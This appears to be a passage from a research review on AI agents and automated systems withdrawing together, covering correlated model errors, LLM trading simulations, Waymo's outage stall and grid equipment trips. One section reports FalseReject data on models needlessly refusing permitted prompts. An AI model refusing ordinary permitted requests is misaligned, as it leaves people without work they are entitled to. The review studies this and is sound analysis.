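Operators may be able to override the agent. In this example, a hospital could, at least in principle, lower the confidence threshold and let the agent decide more cases. But someone must know that the threshold exists, have permission to change it, and be willing to take responsibility for the extra mistakes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the knowledge and control that regulators expect users to have lies elsewhere in the AI supply chain. The developer may know about a model's weaknesses but not how a hospital uses it, while the hospital has the opposite problem. If the provider has cut off the agent or recalled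 the model, the hospital has nothing to override.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people who rely too heavily on an automated system can lose the ability to control it meaningfully. Staff who review 50 cases an hour at least stay in practice. If the agent improves until it defers only two an hour, the hospital will be tempted to employ fewer reviewers, and those who remain will have less experience of difficult cases. A more reliable agent can therefore leave users with a worse substitute when it stops.

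### 6. The stopping makes the stress worse

Sometimes stopping is the safest thing an agent can do. An agent that doesn't understand a new illness should not guess, and a model with a serious security flaw should not stay in service just because people depend on it. Treating every withdrawal as a failure would encourage companies to keep faulty systems running.

Whether stopping is safe depends partly on what happens to the people waiting. Suppose the hospital agents would be wrong in 15% of the doubtful cases. If each agent decided the 500 cases an hour that its hospital's staff can't review, it would make about 75 mistakes an hour. If it defers them, it makes none, but 500 more people join the queue every hour. For a patient with a minor rash, waiting is better than a 15% chance of error, but for someone having a heart attack it is far worse. The agent's rule was sensible when deferred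 patients saw someone within minutes, but it becomes dangerous when they wait 15 hours.

In the hospital example, though, the agents that stop cause harm without making any other agent stop. The illness reached all 40 hospitals independently. Markets have a path for contagion because one firm's exit moves the price that the others watch. Many AI services have no such path. If one shop's help desk refuses a question, another shop's agent receives no sign of the refusal.

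One way a failure could spread is through demand for computing capacity. Suppose three model providers each serve a third of all agents, one fails, and its customers switch evenly to the other two, which then each receive 50% more requests. If each has room for only 20% more, it will have to throttle some customers, possibly including those who never used the failed provider. Arranging a backup is sensible for each customer, but the more customers do it, the bigger the surge in requests to the remaining providers.

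Timing also matters, even without contagion between agents. *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides (Danielsson, 2026), makes this point about cyberattacks. On a calm day, an attack on a bank is costly but manageable. The same attack on 16 March 2020, during the rush for cash at the start of the pandemic, would have deepened the crisis, because institutions unsure of being paid hoard cash that others need. An AI outage in payments could also deepen a crisis in this way. But even a complete joint withdrawal might be only a nuisance if hardly anyone needs the service more urgently in a crisis, as with agents that write product descriptions.

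## How alike AI agents behave in tests and simulated markets

Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes and have let groups of models trade in simulated markets. This work provides good evidence that AI agents resemble one another even when different companies built them, but nearly all of that evidence concerns wrong answers and bad trades. Researchers have done much less to find out whether models stop working at the same moment.

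### How a better shared tool can make people worse off

Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can reduce total welfare even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces, because its users all make the same mistakes.

A medical example shows how this can happen. Suppose two doctors examine every scan, each misses 10% of tumours, and their mistakes are independent. Both then miss the same tumour 1% of the time. If one doctor switches to a program that misses only 8%, the chance that both miss a tumour falls to 0.8%. If both switch, they miss the same 8%, so eight times as many tumours go undetected as when neither used it, even though each doctor has become more accurate. If their hospitals track only individual accuracy,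 neither doctor has a reason to switch back.

In theory, the loss need not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Other models might give a different answer. Hiring is also fairly forgiving, since an employer who overlooks the best applicant can usually hire a slightly worse one. Someone who needs to sell shares when every market maker has left may find no buyer at any reasonable price.

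### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It leaves out questions they get right because two accurate models would agree on most questions just by being correct. Among 71 models on a public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

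People would presumably also give the same wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. These figures therefore show that models' mistakes are far from independent, but not that models are more alike than people are. Kim and colleagues cite one direct comparison, in which Wenger and Kenett found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

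More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. According to a regression on the smaller leaderboard, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation less accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 52% of the time. For two models one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74%. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points. On the larger leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added only about 5 points, while a shared developer added 7 and a shared underlying architecture added 8. Both capability and common origin make models more alike, but it isn't clear which matters more.

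Customers also can't always tell which models have a common origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A firm that used one to check the other's work would have caught almost none of these mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also ran a hiring test that comes closer to withdrawal, because it measured how often every employer rejected the same applicant. Twenty models scored 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so the figure does not reflect shared error alone.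 The employers hired the best people when they all used the latest models. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but in this test their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, confirmed the link with capability using a measure that corrects for accuracy. In its simplest form, the measure starts with the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and compares this with what independent models of the same accuracy would produce:

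similarity = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so the expected share is 82%. If the observed share is 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

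Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that more accurate models were more alike. Shared mistakes on the hardest questions don't seem to explain this, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind people usually build agents on.

### Newer evidence from forecasting and trading

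Multiple-choice tests are very different from the work that agents do. Several 2026 studies used more realistic tasks and also found correlated errors, though for different reasons.

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models from different developers read evidence and judged how real-world events had turned out. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.53 and 0.69. The models often failed on the same questions because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. These shared failures reflect a common shock more than a common decision rule, and replacing one of the models would not improve the evidence.

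*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents bet on 50 questions. If each agent had been wrong independently 44% of the time, all ten would have been wrong together on about one question in 3,700. But all ten were right together or wrong together much more often than independent errors would produce. The suspected cause is preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers models towards the kind of answer that raters prefer.

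Wang and Saxena cite this work as showing that ten such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for this equivalent number is N/(1 + (N − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between the forecasters' errors. A value of 1.4 for ten forecasters implies a correlation of about 0.68, at which even a million forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

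Errors can also be biased in one direction. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured language models' live trading calls and found that their shared error was excessive optimism about prices. It also cites evidence from real markets that orders for shares in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT launched. This is consistent with more investors relying on the same models, but other things also changed in those years. A shared tendency to buy is nearly the opposite of a shared tendency to cancel bids, so it may be weak evidence about withdrawal.

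Agents that run on the same model can still behave differently. *Machine Spirits* (2026) simulated asset markets, each populated by copies of a single language model. With some models, the copies settled on a similar wrong strategy and the price formed a bubble, though their forecasts still varied considerably. With others, there was no large bubble, and most of the forecasting error came from differences between the copies.

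### Trading agents with the same information

Ross and colleagues tried to separate useful similarity from harmful similarity. If a share worth $120 is trading at $100, every competent trader should want to buy it, so this agreement shouldn't count as a risk. The researchers wrote 64 scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They asked seven language models five times what they would trade in each scenario, and averaged each model's answers. They then used a regression to remove the part of each model's trading that responded to the price gap, and measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

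The remainders were clearly correlated. Their variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging ten independent models would have reduced it to about 0.002. Because of the correlation, averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, about half of the single-model variance.

Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by a knowledge test or by users' ratings. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that the obvious remedy, using models from more companies, does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

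That conclusion goes somewhat further than 21 pairs can support. The study lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same provider. Three pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and Kim and colleagues did find one in a dataset with about 60,000 pairs. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can strongly influence the result. The evidence that capable models resemble one another is stronger, because three quite different studies found this resemblance.

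The remainders also include some sensible trading. If every model becomes a little more cautious when volatility rises, this counts as correlated behaviour even though the caution may be right. In studying withdrawal, this is a reason to take the result more seriously, because market makers often leave together for sensible reasons.

Ross and colleagues then ran a simulated market for 100 rounds. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest traded at random. As language models replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. With only language models trading, the average error ranged from 1.33, for the model that responded most strongly to mispricing, to 2.10, for the most cautious one. Acting alike helped here because the agents had sound information and all pushed the price in the right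 direction. But volatility tended to rise as the models' share of trading grew.

The result reversed when every agent read the same false commentary, which claimed that the estimate they were shown of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. The pricing error in a market of only language models was then five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of the models' orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral commentary to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model.

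The commentary in this test was unanimous, appeared in every round and told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how well the models follow instructions. Each condition also had only three runs. The result is still good evidence that the same similarity between agents can improve or damage a market, depending on what they read.

Ross and colleagues attribute most of the similarity between agents from different model families to their identical starting cash and shares. The agents therefore reached their limits at about the same time, whichever model they used. This is relevant to withdrawal because an agent that has run out of cash can't buy, however cheap the asset becomes. The Indian traders of 2006 who all held the same shares had a similar problem, and model training played no part in either case.

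### Trading agents with different information

In Ross and colleagues' market, all the agents read the same commentary. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own information and found that the agents acted much more independently. Hansen and Lee, both economists in the Federal Reserve System, repeated an earlier experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, with four language models in place of the people.

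In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader can see all the earlier trades and receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. A computer sets the price at the asset's expected value given those trades. The price starts at 50, rises to 70 if the first trader buys, and rises to about 84 if the second does too. Before seeing the hint, traders must state what they would do if it were good and if it were bad, so the researchers can identify traders who would ignore the hint.

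In one version, prices respond fully to each trade, and a trader should always follow the hint. In the other, the computer sets prices as if most trades contained no information, so prices respond slowly and a trader sometimes does better by following the crowd.

| Decision | People, full response | AI, full response | People, slow response | AI, slow response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good hint and sell on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
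| Follow one hint, but don't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade whatever the hint | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Don't trade, whatever the hint | 12.3% | 0.10% | 16.5% | 0.00% |

(A few people also traded against their hints, which the AI agents never did.)

The AI agents ignored their hints less often than the professionals did, and when they ignored one, they traded against the crowd. They didn't follow the crowd even in the slow-response version, where doing so would have been profitable in over a third of their decisions.

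The closest thing to withdrawal in the experiment is refusing to trade regardless of the hint. People did this in roughly one in eight decisions when prices responded fully and one in six when prices responded slowly, while the AI agents almost never did. Counting each hint separately also captures traders who would sit out on only one of them. By that count, AI agents declined to trade about 15% of the time when prices responded fully and 1% when they responded slowly, compared with 22% and 27% for people.

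This experiment does not show that AI market makers would stay in a crisis. A trader who sat out gave up a chance of profit, but others could still trade because the computer always quoted a price. The experiment had no loss limits, faulty data or inventory that might fall in value. The agents also had little to fear, since changing the experimental currency's value, even to zero, made little difference to their decisions.

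How often agents sat out depended heavily on the model. With a full price response, Amazon's Nova Pro declined to trade on one of the two hints in 61% of decisions, and Meta's Llama 3 never did. A market with both models would respond in more varied ways than a market with only one, at least under these calm conditions.

The agents may act less independently in professional use. Hansen and Lee also ran a version that told the agents when following the crowd was the most profitable choice, as a rough stand-in for a financial firm's tuning. In the slow-response version, the share of decisions in which agents made the same trade whatever their hint rose from 0% to 59%, and most of these decisions followed the crowd. A sentence in the instructions changed the agents' behaviour more than the choice of model did, so firms that give different models the same instructions could still end up with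 agents that follow a common rule.

The agents' explanations suggest that they resisted the crowd partly because they weren't paying attention to it. In nearly two-thirds of cases, they valued the asset from their own hint alone and ignored the earlier trades. Agents like this won't copy one another, but they will still act alike if they all receive the same hint. This probably explains most of the apparent conflict with Ross and colleagues' findings. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, finds mixed evidence on herding.

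In one variation, Hansen and Lee tested the agents in unfamiliar conditions by using red for good news and green for bad news, reversing the usual convention, and explained this clearly in the instructions. About a quarter of decisions were then the opposite of what the hints implied, and one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made nearly all of them. The share of decisions to sit out rose from 0.1% to 5% in the full-response version and stayed at zero in the slow-response version. Confusing conditions therefore produced many more wrong trades than withdrawals. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the reversed colours without trouble.

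### Agents that sell during a crash

Wang and Saxena tested agents under conditions closer to market stress. They first asked three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, what they would do with a holding of 300 shares in a range of situations. They then simulated hundreds of agents that made each choice as often as the models had.

All three models usually sold everything when they read the same false headline. When they saw only prices, OpenAI's model didn't trade at all. DeepSeek's often sold after a large fall if the holding was already losing money. Google's sometimes bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if the holding was losing money. A test that used only the headline would have made the three models look nearly the same.

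These differences mattered in the simulated market. Wang and Saxena had an outside seller push the price down by 9.2%, about as much as in the May 2010 crash, and then added 400 agents. In the table, "bargain hunters" are simulated traders who buy whenever the price is below the asset's true value.

| Who was in the market | Average deepest fall |
|---|---|
| No AI agents | 9.2% |
| 400 agents based on OpenAI's model | 9.2% |
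| 400 agents based on Google's model | 10.8% |
| 400 agents, a third based on each model | 12.8% |
| 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model, acting at varied intervals | 13.3% |
| 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model | 17.3% |
| No AI agents, and half as much buying by bargain hunters | 18.4% |

The study's finding that AI agents nearly double the size of a crash therefore applies to only one of the three models. Mixing the models removed more than half of the extra fall, and varying how often agents acted removed almost half. Mixing models helped much less after the false headline, when 400 agents crashed the market in every run whether they used one model or three.

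The last row is the most interesting for the question of withdrawal. Halving the bargain hunters' buying did slightly more damage than adding 400 agents that sold into the crash. Wang and Saxena included that row as a robustness check, and it doesn't involve AI, but it suggests that losing buyers can be at least as harmful as gaining sellers. When they combined 400 DeepSeek agents with half the usual buying, the price fell by 31.6%.

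Wang and Saxena also simulated the trading pause that American exchanges use for individual large stocks. The pause starts when the price stays for 15 seconds at 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes. It did not start in any of 300 runs with the false headline. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

Two controls that work outside the model did much better. One freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, and the other stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Together they brought the 17.3% crash back down to 9.2% and reduced the fall after the false headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The loss limit worked only because it made agents stop trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a rule that sold an agent's shares at the same 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks led to a fall of more than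 half, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits.

The freeze is itself a shared rule that makes every agent withdraw at once, sometimes needlessly. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 agents based on Google's model an average of 2.4 times because their own trades had moved the price. This was harmless in the simulation, where the bargain hunters kept buying throughout.

### Do models refuse the same requests?

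Outside markets, refusal is the easiest form of withdrawal to measure. *FalseReject* (2025), a study of needless refusals, compared which prompts seven models declined to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. Both therefore refused about 56% of the prompts that at least one of them refused. For some of the other models, including Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the overlap was above 80%.

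These numbers are hard to interpret without each model's overall refusal rate. A 67% overlap would be little more than chance would produce if Claude refused 60% of all the prompts in the test, but it would be strong evidence of a shared rule if Claude refused only 10%.

Even so, Claude answered about a third of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused. *FalseReject* concludes that refusals depend significantly on each developer's approach to alignment as well as on the prompt. If so, a second provider may protect users better from refusals than from errors. These models are now old, however, and developers may have since become more alike in what they refuse.

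No similar comparison appears to exist for deferral, the form of withdrawal most like a market maker's decision to stop quoting. Deferral would also be harder to study, because much of it depends on thresholds that each customer sets and may not publish.

### The missing test of withdrawal

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, warns that learning agents acting as market makers could all withdraw under stress and cause a sudden collapse in market depth. This is plausible, but no published experiment seems to have used a group of language models as market makers and let them choose to withdraw. In existing simulations, either the AI has a different role or a formula determines when market makers withdraw.

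| Study | What the AI decides | What the suppliers of liquidity do |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | What to buy or sell | Always quote, with a fixed spread of 0.5% |
| Hansen and Lee | What to buy or sell | Always quote a single price |
| Wang and Saxena | What to buy or sell | Always buy below the true value |
| *Behavioral Prior Elicitation* | How each type of trader tends to behave, before trading starts | Leave when volatility passes a preset threshold |
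| *CrashGym* | Which rescue measure to use | Reduce their depth by a formula |
| *Robust Market Making* | Whether one market maker should quote | Can leave, but there is only one |
| Aldridge | Whether to stay, learning from profits and losses | Can leave, but all have the same costs |

*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) uses a language model to help set the range of behaviour for 100 simulated traders. Each market maker gets a different volatility threshold and cancels its quotes when volatility exceeds it, so the market makers leave one after another. A simulation like this can show how staggered exits affect prices, but not whether real AI agents would stagger their exits, because the researchers built the staggering in.

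In *CrashGym*, by Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), the market maker reduces the depth it offers as prices become more turbulent, to as little as a quarter of normal, but it never widens its spread or leaves completely. The language model acts more like a regulator, choosing between making indebted traders sell early and posting a large standing bid. In the main test, the model chose better after experimenting on a copy of the market. The study doesn't test whether the model would keep quoting if it were the market maker.

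*Robust Market Making* (2025) lets a trained program decide whether to quote. The program, which is not a language model, learns by playing against an adversary that represents the rest of the market. The study concludes that refusing to quote effectively limits a market maker's risk. Because it has only one market maker, it can't show what happens to the rest of the market when many learn to do this. Aldridge's market makers do learn to leave together, but they are simple learners with identical costs.

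Evidence from real trading is no better. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that none of the studies it reviewed applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, and that none recorded coordination between firms in a live market. Such measures would usually miss an agent that withdraws by cancelling its bids, because they are calculated from purchases and sales.

The missing experiment would not be especially difficult. Researchers could give ten language-model agents some money and let them quote prices in a simulated market, with the option to stop at any time. The shocks should be moderate, since a large enough shock would drive out even agents that had nothing in common. If each agent independently left half the time, all ten would leave together in about one run in 1,000. Even five such exits in 100 runs would therefore be strong evidence that something linked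 their decisions.

To find the cause, the researchers could vary one thing at a time. They could give the same model different instructions, give different models the same instructions, or change only the agents' starting positions or data feeds. The results so far suggest that instructions and starting positions could matter as much as the model. The researchers could also usefully record how long the agents stayed out of the market and whether human traders in the same market did any better.

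For other services, researchers could run an even simpler version, sending the same difficult cases to several companies' medical or customer-service agents and recording which agents refused or asked for human help. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already collect many models' answers to the same questions, and they urge the people who run them to track how correlated the models are. Those leaderboards could also record refusals and requests for human help.

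## Robotaxis, solar inverters and data centres that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and that evening Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions across the city. This is probably the best-documented case outside finance of AI agents withdrawing together, because Waymo and the city both had to explain it to a regulator.

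### Waiting for an answer

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that the car sometimes also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can safely cross, and waits for an answer. On an ordinary day the answer comes promptly, so the rule adds a short delay and may prevent a crash.

Some traffic lights were dark from noon, but the cars had little trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stayed at their junctions, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. The filing doesn't explain why the surge came so late. The sun had set shortly before 5, which may have made the junctions harder to judge, and traffic was getting worse anyway.

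Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, roughly two per car. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a crowded merge. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

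A fleet can handle most junctions correctly and still have many cars stopped at once, because all the cars rely on the same group of helpers. Suppose 800 cars each drive for 20 minutes between requests, and 50 helpers each take a minute to answer one. About 40 cars are then stopped at any time. If the cars instead need help after every 10 minutes of driving, they would need about 73 answers a minute, but the helpers can give only 50. The queue grows until 500 cars are moving and 300 are stopped, for an average of six minutes each. Doubling the requests per mile has increased the number of stopped cars about eightfold.

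These numbers are invented because Waymo has not published the real ones. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars and couldn't say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The remote workers may not have been the only bottleneck, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention the networks.

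### Ambulances, fire engines and buses

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Waymos blocked public transport in seven of the incidents.

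Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The mayor resorted to texting Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The surge had therefore overwhelmed both the normal way to get a car moving and the backup.

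The agency warns that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also thinks many incidents went unrecorded because staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A taxi that stops taking passengers still occupies the road, whereas a market maker leaves the market as soon as it cancels its bids. Some robotaxis also blocked others, a physical form of contagion. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, points out that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the company's system treats each car as independent.

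Waymo says it set up the confirmation rule early in its deployment and that the rule worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. In effect, the threshold for requesting help now rises when helpers are scarce. This might lead to more mistakes, but Waymo has not published data on that. On 14 August, CPUC (2026) approved the company's updated passenger safety plan and a larger service area.

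### More stopped robotaxis in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters (2026) quoted a police officer as saying at least 100 were affected. Several rear-end collisions followed. TechNode (2026) reported that emergency buttons in the cars failed and customer hotlines were busy. The police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026).

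*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, states that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule to stop where they were. This is plausible, and one passenger said that customer service had blamed a network fault. But Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the commentary is right, the common shock that stopped the cars together came from the fleet's own infrastructure, without any external disaster.

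Waymo resumed most of its San Francisco service the next day. Baidu's cars stayed off Wuhan's roads for four months and then returned only to some outlying districts. China meanwhile suspended robotaxi authorisations and resumed them in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026).

Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco again on 4 July, when crowds and traffic around the fireworks immobilised dozens of them. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that idling cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. The mechanism differed from December's, because an empty battery is a physical limit rather than a cautious rule. Mayor Daniel Lurie nevertheless cited both events when he asked the state for tougher standards, writing that "regulating for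 typical conditions is no longer enough" (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

### Solar inverters in the Blue Cut fire

Power grids provide cleaner evidence about shared rules, because engineers can often identify the exact setting that made a device stop.

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current of the grid. In North America, the current alternates at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). This frequency falls when generators supply less power than customers use. A very low frequency can damage equipment, so inverters disconnect if they detect one.

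On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in Southern California reached a group of major transmission lines. At 11:45 a.m. it short-circuited a 500-kilovolt line, and protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as it should. Solar output fell by 1,178 megawatts (MW), about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, even though no solar plant lost its connection to the grid.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards, investigated the loss. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of it to inverters that measured a frequency below 57 Hz, although the grid's true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. The inverters measured it wrongly because they calculated frequency almost instantly from the voltage wave, which the short circuit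 had suddenly shifted and distorted.

A small shift in the wave is enough to cause this error. One cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz and 17.5 at 57 Hz, so a delay of 0.9 milliseconds makes a single cycle look like 57 Hz, although real inverters use a more complicated calculation. These inverters disconnected after 10 milliseconds, less than one full cycle, so there was no time for the reading to return to normal.

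About 450 MW more was lost when inverters paused because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal. They took about two minutes to return to full output.

The 57 Hz setting came from a misreading of an ambiguous table in NERC's own standard. The table listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz or below, meaning that a generator was allowed to disconnect there to protect itself. Manufacturers and solar developers thought it was required to, so they adopted this as a common setting.

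Manufacturers confirmed the cause by playing recordings of the disturbance back into their inverters. One model again measured a frequency close to 57 Hz. The market studies had less direct evidence because their records didn't show which limit caused a firm to stop. The fire caused 15 line faults of roughly the same size and duration that day, but only four reduced solar output. So the severity of the shock alone did not determine how the inverters responded.

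A generator that disconnects because it misreads the grid frequency as low can lower the actual frequency. The dip to 59.867 Hz was harmless, but NERC warns that a much larger loss of generation could trigger automatic blackouts for some customers. WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, lists four similar losses from 2024, including one of 1,046 MW of solar and wind power.

### Data centres in Virginia

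In July 2024 the grid lost demand rather than generation. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes what happened after a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line at about 7 p.m. on 10 July. Many line faults clear within moments, so the line's controls automatically tried to switch it back on, three times from each end. This fault was permanent, so every attempt made the voltage drop again. Two of the attempts were simultaneous, so together with the original fault they caused six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds.

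Nearby data centres can switch to batteries when the voltage drops and return to the grid afterwards. But after three drops within a minute, many of them move to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. The third drop came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, data centres drawing about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was roughly 1,500 MW.

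Repeatedly testing the line was reasonable, and so was disconnecting from an unreliable supply after three voltage drops. Together, the two rules caused a city's worth of demand to disappear suddenly after one part broke. Voltage and frequency rose because generators were producing more power than was being used. Neither reached a dangerous level, though operators had to lower the voltage.

A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reported that about 3,800 MW of data centre demand, nearly 4% of the demand on its system, disconnected after another line failed. This time there was contagion, because the first data centres to disconnect raised the voltage, which triggered a second wave of about 1,100 MW. PJM has since proposed ride-through rules, which would require equipment to stay connected through a defined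 range of disturbances.

### Safe for one machine, harmful for all

| | Waymo, December 2025 | Blue Cut fire, 2016 | Virginia, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Power cut and dark traffic lights | Short circuit lasting 42 milliseconds | Six voltage drops in 82 seconds |
| Shared rule | Wait for a remote worker's answer | Disconnect below 57 Hz; pause below 90% voltage | Leave after three drops in a minute |
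| What stopped | 829 cars made 1,593 long stops, for various reasons | 1,178 MW of supply | About 1,500 MW of demand |
| Return to service | Most cars drove on once they could | About two-thirds within five minutes | Mostly by hand, after hours |

In each case, a needless stop by one machine does very little harm, while failing to stop might mean a crash, a burnt-out inverter or damaged computers. An careful engineer considering only that machine would probably choose a cautious rule. But when thousands of machines follow such rules, they remove a large share of supply or demand when the wider system is already disturbed.

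Grid operators may not see the danger coming. They keep enough reserve power to cover their largest single loss, such as one big power station. Hundreds of small solar plants with the same setting can behave like one very large plant, even though they seem safer than one big station because they are unlikely to break down in the same second. In NERC's simulations, a single fault could push the voltage below the 90% threshold at inverters supplying about 7,200 MW, six times the loss in the Blue Cut fire.

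These cases remove one doubt about the market analogy by showing that joint withdrawal doesn't depend on a desire to avoid losses or on guesses about what others will do. Shared settings and a common disturbance were enough to make the inverters disconnect together. The absence of strategy may also make the problem easier to fix. An inverter will follow a new setting, whereas a market maker that has to keep quoting can still protect itself by offering a terrible price.

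The data centres are the weakest example of withdrawal, because they are the grid's customers and their own users may have noticed nothing when backup power took over. But they are the closest parallel to separate organisations deploying AI agents with similar thresholds. They had different owners and various makes of equipment, yet many ended up with a limit of about three voltage drops in a minute.

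Only the robotaxis are AI agents. The inverters and the data centres' power switches compared a measurement with a fixed threshold. The robotaxis in San Francisco sent requests to humans because their AI was uncertain, but even they kept waiting because of a rule that Waymo's engineers had chosen. All those cars belonged to one company, so the episode is good evidence that a single fleet can defer to humans all at once, but not that agents from different companies would.

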